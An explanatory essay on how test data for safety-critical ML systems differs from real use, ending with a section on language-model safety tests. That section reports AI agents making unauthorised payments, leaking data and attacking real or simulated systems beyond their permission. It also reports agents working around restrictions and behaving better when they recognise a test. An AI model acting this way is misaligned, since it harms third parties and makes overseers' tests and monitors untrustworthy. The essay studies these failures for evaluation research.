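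Low contrast was the clearest gap, since MNIST has few or no faint digits. AIST darkened all 10,000 test images to imitate them, and accuracy fell from 99.20% to 97.66%, as mistakes rose from 80 to 234. After retraining on the original training digits and darkened copies, the network scored 99.40% on both the original and darkened test images. By working from the list of conditions, AIST had found a weakness that the usual test score did not show and that was easy to fix. However, AIST did not collect faint writing from real envelopes, and darkened MNIST digits are only a stand-in for it.

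AIST treats an MNIST classifier as suitable for people in the United States and says that one for Japan would need retraining on Japanese handwriting. But in NIST's 1992 experiment, the error rate was four times as high for one group of Americans as for another, so country is too broad a condition for judging whether a classifier is suitable.

AIST's specification also prohibits nines with an open loop because they look like fours, although its later list of shapes includes them. People who address letters will not have read the specification and may still write nines this way. Leaving open nines out of the test set would raise the score without reducing the number of misdirected letters, unless the machine could recognise such digits and pass them to a clerk.

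### High coverage without any fog

A coverage score measures the data against a list of conditions, so it can't show that the list is incomplete. For example, *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) describes a test of a railway system whose network labels the parts of an image as track, road, people and so on. The test images covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels.

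The weather labels included sun, rain and cloud but not fog. Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the test images, and the network's score fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. This score is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area the two cover, averaged over the classes. The absence of fog had not lowered the coverage score because none of the 714 pairs included fog. Coverage also doesn't measure how many images contain each pair, since one image is enough to cover it.

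They propose to build test sets in four steps:

1. Choose a measure of data quality, such as pair coverage, and name the kind of fault that it should help to find.
2. Measure the test set, and add data if it misses the target.
3. Run the network on the new data. A lower score means that the new data have exposed a weakness.
4. Repeat with another measure that addresses a different kind of fault.

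In a second trial, on stop signs, artificial snow raised the share of missed signs from 3.3% to 32.6%. The third step favours data on which the network does badly, so the finished test set is good for finding such weaknesses but not for estimating the failure rate in use.

### Collections of real variation

Several public datasets contain variation that nobody created with a program. The best known collection is WILDS, by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), which has ten datasets from different applications. Every example has a label for its source, such as a hospital, a camera or a region. If $P_d$ is the distribution of examples from source $d$, the training and test data are two mixtures of these sources:

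$$P_{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}P_d,\qquad P_{\text{test}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}}P_d .$$

Some of the datasets take their test data from entirely new sources. Others use the training sources in different proportions, and the usual score is the accuracy on the worst source. One dataset has more than half a million satellite images to be classified by land use. A standard classifier got 55.3% right on test images from the Americas and 32.8% on those from Africa, although its training data included both regions. An average over all regions would have hidden most of this difference.

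WILDS also includes the tissue images that Miller and colleagues used, on which networks with equal scores did very differently at a new hospital. The 455,954 images come from only five hospitals. For a buyer at a sixth hospital, the number of hospitals matters more than the number of images, and five is a very small sample.

Koh and colleagues included in WILDS only datasets in which a change of source clearly lowers performance. They left out others where it did not, including a test of object recognition in driving images from new locations. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to encourage better training methods, but it means WILDS can't show how often a change of source lowers performance.

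Those driving images came from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 labelled road scenes. AIST chose the same collection for another of its trials after comparing about a dozen public driving datasets. Only two recorded both the weather and the time of day, and one of those had no labels for objects. BDD100K is still uneven, with plenty of clear daytime scenes and very few tunnels. A developer who takes real images from such a collection will probably have to gather more for the rarer conditions.

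ObjectNet, released by Barbu and colleagues in 2019, was designed to counter biases in how people usually photograph objects. Online workers used a phone app to photograph objects such as chairs and teapots against varied backgrounds, at unusual angles and from different viewpoints. The performance of models that did well on ImageNet dropped by 40–45%. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argued that many of the pictures show several objects, while the models were built to name only one. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) therefore measured the drop again with boxes drawn around the objects. According to *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021), classifying the object on its own removes a large part of the drop.

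The right figure depends on the system. If another program finds each object and crops the picture, the smaller drop applies. If the classifier receives the whole cluttered scene, its task is closer to the original test.

Realistic test sets can also become less useful with repeated use. ObjectNet's licence forbids using the dataset to tune any model, as *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) notes, and anyone who posts one of its pictures online must keep the red border. The border presumably helps people gathering training images recognise and exclude the picture. But the licence can't stop a developer from testing many models on ObjectNet and publishing only the best one.

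### An emergency brake with a complete safety case

Few companies publish the evidence that their safety-critical networks are safe. A Swedish team built an emergency braking system called SMIRK partly to fill this gap, and *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes its full safety case. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. When the radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects objects that don't resemble the training data. If the object passes both checks and meets a few simple rules, the car brakes.

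The team limited the operating conditions to a car driving at up to 70 km/h on a simple rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even for these narrow conditions, the safety case needed all 34 pieces of documentation that the AMLAS method calls for.

The team scripted 616 scenarios for each of eight pedestrian figures, varying their speed, direction and distance. It added 100 scenarios with objects such as cones and spheres, which should not trigger braking. The mix of figures roughly matched Swedish traffic deaths rather than the Swedish population. Half the figures were men, who make up 39% of the population but 57% of the pedestrians killed. For fairness, the team raised the share of women somewhat above their share of deaths.

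No figure appeared in more than one of the three sets of data. The developers trained the network on two men and a woman, and made their own tests on another man and woman. Engineers from a different company ran the final test on a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. These are the results:

| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
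| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

Without the anomaly detector, SMIRK would have failed the third requirement, partly because the network mistook pyramids for people. The detector corrected this but made SMIRK miss far more pedestrians at close range.

Most of those extra misses involved one figure, the construction worker. The anomaly detector raised the number of images in which SMIRK missed him from 54 to 2,600, while the number for the businesswoman rose only from 74 to 87. The published counts imply that SMIRK missed him in more than 8% of the images within 50 metres, although it met the 7% limit on average. He may have looked unfamiliar because none of the training figures wore work clothes. Such an error could be serious because once SMIRK rejects an object as unfamiliar, it keeps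 rejecting it.

Borg and colleagues checked separately whether SMIRK met the limits for the child, the figure it missed most often overall, and found that it did. Most of these misses occurred when the child was more than 80 metres away, outside the required range. Checking each figure separately at each distance would have drawn attention to the construction worker too.

The team also tested the whole system. There were 2,430 possible combinations of starting position, distance, figure, walking speed, direction and car speed, and 25 scenarios were enough to cover every pair of values. SMIRK braked in all 25, including the four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres in front of the car. If the 25 scenarios had been a random sample of emergencies, braking in all of them would still be consistent with failing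 to brake in 11% of emergencies.

The simulator limited the evidence. Only scripted objects appeared on the road, so the tests contained no dogs, bins or posters of people that might trigger false braking. Every pedestrian also had the same radar signature. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that a more detailed radar model could have changed the results, and warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

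### Do simulated and real tests agree?

A simulator can hide real failures by being easier than reality, or it can add problems of its own, so that engineers spend time on faults the real system doesn't have. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving. Only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. More realistic images therefore often come without evidence that a system would pass or fail the same tests in reality.

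*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared simulated tests of a self-driving car with tests on a real track. The team built a detailed digital copy of a test track in California and simulated the car turning right as a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. A program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. The team then picked cases that represented different kinds of behaviour and repeated them on the track with a real car and a dummy pedestrian.

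Five of the eight track runs based on unsafe simulations (62.5%) were also unsafe, and in one the car hit the dummy. Among runs based on safe simulations, 93.3% were safe. The simulator was clearly useful for choosing track tests, but the 62.5% figure is very uncertain because it comes from only eight runs.

Even with the 93.3% figure, the simulator could miss most of the real failures. If a developer simulates 10,000 cases and 100 turn out unsafe, the measured rates imply that about 63 of those 100 would be unsafe in reality, along with about 660 of the 9,900 that passed. The true number of missed failures is probably lower, because the team did not choose its track cases at random and many simulated passes may have had a wide safety margin. Still, a developer who repeats only the simulated failures on a track will not find out how often the simulator passes unsafe cases.

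*Mind the Gap!* (2021) found that a small model car's network had some failures that appeared only in the real world. The real car also kept to its path less accurately than the simulated one, probably because of changing light, friction and mechanical delays. The study suggests that testers can look for false confidence with little effort by repeating simulated successes in reality, starting with those where the network was least certain.

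### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Real images can also give misleading results if they come from better conditions than the system will encounter in use. In earlier tests, Google's network for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina was about as accurate as specialists. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede and colleagues (2020) studied how nurses used the network in 11 clinics in Thailand.

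In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%) as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no properly darkened room for taking the photographs. Patients whose images were rejected could be sent to a specialist elsewhere, which meant another journey. Slow internet connections delayed results for other patients.

A test on good photographs does not measure how often a system will reject images in a clinic, or what happens to those patients afterward. If a system accepts 79% of images and is right about 95% of those, it gives a correct answer for only 75% of all images. Rejecting a bad image is safer than guessing, so the network was arguably working as it should, but a clinic could not tell from the earlier accuracy figures how many patients would leave without a result. A test set for this purpose has to include every photograph that nurses take in ordinary rooms, and record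 what happens to the patient after a rejection.

### Rare events and disputed labels

Even data collected in the right place has gaps. Developers can't drive far enough to meet every rare but dangerous situation by chance. They can stage the situations they think of, but Willers and colleagues note that developers may not foresee which ones will confuse a network. Recording more footage also means recording more passers-by, which raises the same consent problem as the photographs in Tiny Images.

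Labels become harder to agree on as scenes become more realistic. Borg and colleagues counted a pedestrian as found only if the predicted box and the true box overlapped by at least half, measured as in the railway test. In one image, the network found the pedestrian, and braking would have been right if the car had been about to hit them. But the overlap was only 0.3, probably because a single stray pixel had made the true box too large, so the result counted as a false detection.

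Distance also matters when scoring a missed detection. A car travelling at 30 km/h is in no danger of hitting a pedestrian 500 metres away, yet a standard score counts missing that pedestrian the same as missing one directly in front of the car. Willers and colleagues recommend scoring only the objects that matter for safety and giving more weight to misses that last for several frames. This requires deciding which objects matter, and excluding too many could hide real failures.

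### Combining the sources

Each kind of test data has a different use. For an emergency brake, a sensible plan could look like this:

| Source | What it is good for | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Small public benchmark | Finding programming errors and comparing training methods cheaply | Its images come from different conditions |
| Simulator | Running thousands of near-collisions without danger | It contains only what someone has modelled |
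| Test track | Checking whether simulated passes and failures are real | It is slow and expensive, and covers few places |
| Recorded ordinary driving | Estimating how often the system brakes without reason | It contains very few real emergencies |
| Monitoring after release | Finding new conditions and changes over time | People are already exposed to the failures it finds |

Testing in this order saves money, because a cheap test can rule out a poor design before anyone books a track. Testers can also use the sources to correct one another. Track results show how far to trust the simulator, and road recordings show which scenarios to add to it.

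Test data from several sources can still make a weak safety case if the sources share the same gaps. If the same list of conditions guides the simulator, the track tests and the collection of recordings, fog can be missing from all three, and agreement between them would be weak evidence of safety. At least some of the test data should therefore come from a random sample of ordinary use, with nobody choosing the conditions in advance.

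## Do tests of language models have the same problem?

Safety tests of language models differ from real use in many of the same ways as MNIST and CIFAR-10 do. They also have two problems that those datasets don't, which are that a model may have seen the test items in training and may notice that it is being tested. Replaying real conversations brings tests closer to ordinary use, but users lose some privacy, outsiders can't repeat the tests, and the tests miss rare dangers.

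### Fixed questions and unusual instructions

A typical safety test gives a model a fixed set of prompts, and a grader, often another language model, decides whether each response is acceptable. An agent, a model that can also browse, run programs or send messages, gets a task in a simulated workplace instead. These tests saturate as image benchmarks do, and a grader's mistakes have the same effect as wrong labels.

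OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes how the company replaced some saturated tests with harder ones based on real conversations that its existing models handled badly. Like the digits that a program picks because a network will probably misread them, these tests help developers find faults but can't show how often the faults occur.

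The instructions a model receives can matter as much as the task. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces where they could cause harm, such as making an unauthorised payment or leaking private data. It ran the tests with and without a standard policy that tells the agent when to ask the user for approval. The policy is on by default for ordinary users.

| Model | Harmful outcomes without the policy | Harmful outcomes with the policy |
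|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Astra is the safest either way, but its advantage over Sol shrinks from a factor of 5.5 to 2.7. Luna and Sol swap ranks, though the differences between them are small. OpenAI designed all of these tasks to tempt agents into mistakes, so even the last column doesn't estimate how often agents make mistakes in actual use.

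The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that wording had a larger effect. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). The overall rate of such attacks would depend on how often real instructions are that clear, which nobody has measured.

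### Test items seen in training

Some CIFAR-10 test images have near-copies in the training set, and classifiers do better on them. Language models train on large amounts of web text, which may include a public test and its answers.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported scores of 100% for Astra and 78.5% for Sol. Because the models might have learned about the older flaws in training, OpenAI also built a version from flaws of the previous three months. A new test like this soon goes out of date, because the next model may be trained on its contents. Its items may also be easier or harder than the old ones, as the new CIFAR-10 images were, so a change in score doesn't prove that a model had memorised the original test.

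Training on scenarios similar to those in a test can cause problems for the test even if the model never sees the test items. The forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a case from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. One set of test scenarios, with planted opportunities to misbehave, closely resembled scenarios used in training. Over the later stages of training, the share of these tests in which the model said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80%.

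OpenAI built two of its tests after Astra's training had finished, so Astra could not have trained on their items. In one of them, the agent runs into a restriction, such as being denied access, and should respect it. Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. However, Astra could still have recognised the situation as a test.

### How often models recognise a test

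An image classifier has no comparable awareness of being tested, although its output may change if a digit is half a pixel off centre.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 83%, compared with 92% for a human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Both people and models were better at recognising tests of agents than chat tests.

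A model that can answer this question when asked may not think of it otherwise. Developers therefore also search the reasoning that many models write before they answer, and count the runs where it mentions a possible test. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood that it was being tested. The GPT-6 Astra card gives rates for several models. The first three rows below come from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage. The others come from real coding tasks at OpenAI and replays of those tasks.

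| Model | Setting | Runs that mention a possible test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's scenarios, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's scenarios, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Replayed coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Replayed coding tasks | 9.6% |
| Several models | The original coding tasks | 0.76% |

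Astra mentioned a test about four times as often in Apollo's scenarios as in the replayed tasks, so the rate depends heavily on which test is used. Newer models also don't score higher on every such measure. When OpenAI counted any reasoning about how the model would be graded or monitored, Astra sometimes scored above Sol and sometimes below it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, according to OpenAI's November system card, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

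Training can raise the rate of evaluation awareness. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn compared an early and a late version of a model from the same training run. The share of test runs with signs of awareness rose from 2% in the early version to 20.6% in the late one.

### What recognition does to a score

Suppose a model recognises a share $r$ of its tests. It misbehaves at a rate $m_1$ in those tests and at a rate $m_0$ in the rest. The test then reports

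$$m_{\text{test}}=(1-r)\,m_0+r\,m_1 .$$

If the model seldom suspects a test in real use, it will misbehave there at a rate close to $m_0$. For example, a model might misbehave 2% of the time when it suspects nothing and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, its measured rate is 1%. A successor that recognises 90% of the tests has a measured rate of 0.2%, although it behaves no better in use. Mowshowitz makes a similar argument about GPT-6.2 Astra, whose scores on most alignment tests resembled its predecessor's. If tests become more misleading over time, a new model may behave worse than its predecessor despite having the same scores.

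The argument depends on models behaving better when they recognise a test. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced test results. The online reference Longterm Wiki summarises an experiment in which researchers altered a model's internal activity so that it mentioned tests less often. The share of runs with such mentions fell from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. This suggests that recognising a test causes the model to behave better, though the alteration may also affect its behaviour in other ways.

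Developers can remove the runs in which a model mentions a test and compare the rest. This misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down, and the remaining runs may involve different kinds of task from those removed. Apollo judged that the low rates of misbehaviour it found in Astra were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because of the model's awareness of being tested and because Apollo had only three days for testing.

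### When a model takes the real world for a test

Recognition can also fail in the opposite direction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such incidents, involving four Claude models and seven test runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) mentions other incidents during cybersecurity tests, including ones at OpenAI, at Meta and in AISI's own testing.

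Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had regularly called their surroundings a simulation. The company later concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers reran parts of the most serious case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

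Mistaking reality for a simulation doesn't explain every case. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Adding hints that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to continue.

Anthropic suggests that training may have contributed to the mistake. Many of its training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure may be biased towards concluding that it is in a simulation. This is a distribution shift like those that mislead image classifiers, except that the model also uses its wrong conclusion to justify what it does next.

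The company's tests before release did not reveal misbehaviour this severe. None had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the situation was simulated or real. Nobody had listed this combination as a condition, just as nobody had listed fog in the railway test.

Anthropic then rebuilt the Mythos 5 situation as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models always first described their surroundings as simulated, which was correct this time. We can't tell from the 30% figure whether they would behave better on real systems or make the same mistake as Mythos 5.

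### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's main remedy is to build tests from records of real use. For GPT-6 Astra, it took 54,218 past tasks from its own employees' work with Codex, its coding agent, and tested the new model in three steps:

1. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had the new model produce that turn.
2. A language model imitated the responses of the agent's tools, and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the workspace.
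3. A monitoring program graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 means something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

Astra received 34 flags of grade 3 (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%), a difference of 39. Both models did the same tasks, so the paired test that Yadav and Bottou used for digits applies. Even if the two models never received a flag on the same task, a difference of $1.7\sqrt{73+34}\approx18$ would be enough to be significant, so Astra's advantage is unlikely to be chance. The advantage remained when OpenAI left out every task in which either model mentioned a test.

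Astra's own rate is less certain. With 34 flags, its margin of error is about a third in either direction. Neither model received a grade 4 flag, which by the rule of three supports an upper limit of about one in 18,000 tasks. This assumes the tasks are independent and the monitor misses nothing. Many tasks probably came from the same employees and projects, so the real limit is higher.

The replays were fairly realistic. OpenAI showed Sol an original and a replay side by side and asked which was real. Sol chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Yet Astra mentioned a test in 9.6% of the replays, while the rate in the original tasks was 0.76%. Part of this difference is due to the change of model, since several older models had produced the original records.

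Replays can also reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. According to Longterm Wiki, OpenAI's work with production data in 2025 uncovered "calculator hacking", a fault in GPT-5.1 caused by a training error.

Rare dangers are harder to catch by simulating deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's paper on the method, still describes traditional tests as crucial for situations that seldom occur in ordinary traffic. Replaying only the last turn is also a poor way to study incidents that develop over many hours. OpenAI warns that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside users.

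For ChatGPT, OpenAI used conversations only from users who allow such use of their data, and first removed account identifiers and identifying information. This limits the loss of privacy, but users who share their data may make different requests than users who don't, much as the census workers who returned NIST's form may have written more carefully than those who didn't. Outside researchers can't rerun the test as they can with CIFAR-10, because OpenAI can't simply publish its users' conversations.

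### Natural scenarios and monitoring

Invented scenarios avoid most of the privacy problem, and designers can make them harder to recognise. Ivanov, who developed a set called LURE, reports making it indistinguishable from production data. Ivanov also argues that models can acceptably suspect a test during real use, as long as they can't tell tests from real use. Making the two indistinguishable would make test scores more informative, but the Anthropic incidents are a strong objection, because a model that suspects a test everywhere may treat real damage as pretend.

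The most natural setting for an agent is the real internet, where its mistakes affect other people. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one of UK AISI's earlier tests, in which Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took unauthorised actions there. To test Astra, UK AISI had language models simulate everything, so that nobody outside could be harmed. Astra sometimes noticed errors in the simulation, and UK AISI could not say how much this influenced Astra's attacks. An isolated copy of real software might be a reasonable compromise, though it takes more work to build and still lacks real people and organisations.

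Monitoring after release measures behaviour under the conditions that matter, and OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools. But this means that a program inspects users' work, and some failures reach users before anyone can fix the cause. Records also help only if someone searches the right ones. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 test transcripts but missed a group of runs that had internet access. Those runs included the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026 and which the company didn't find until August.
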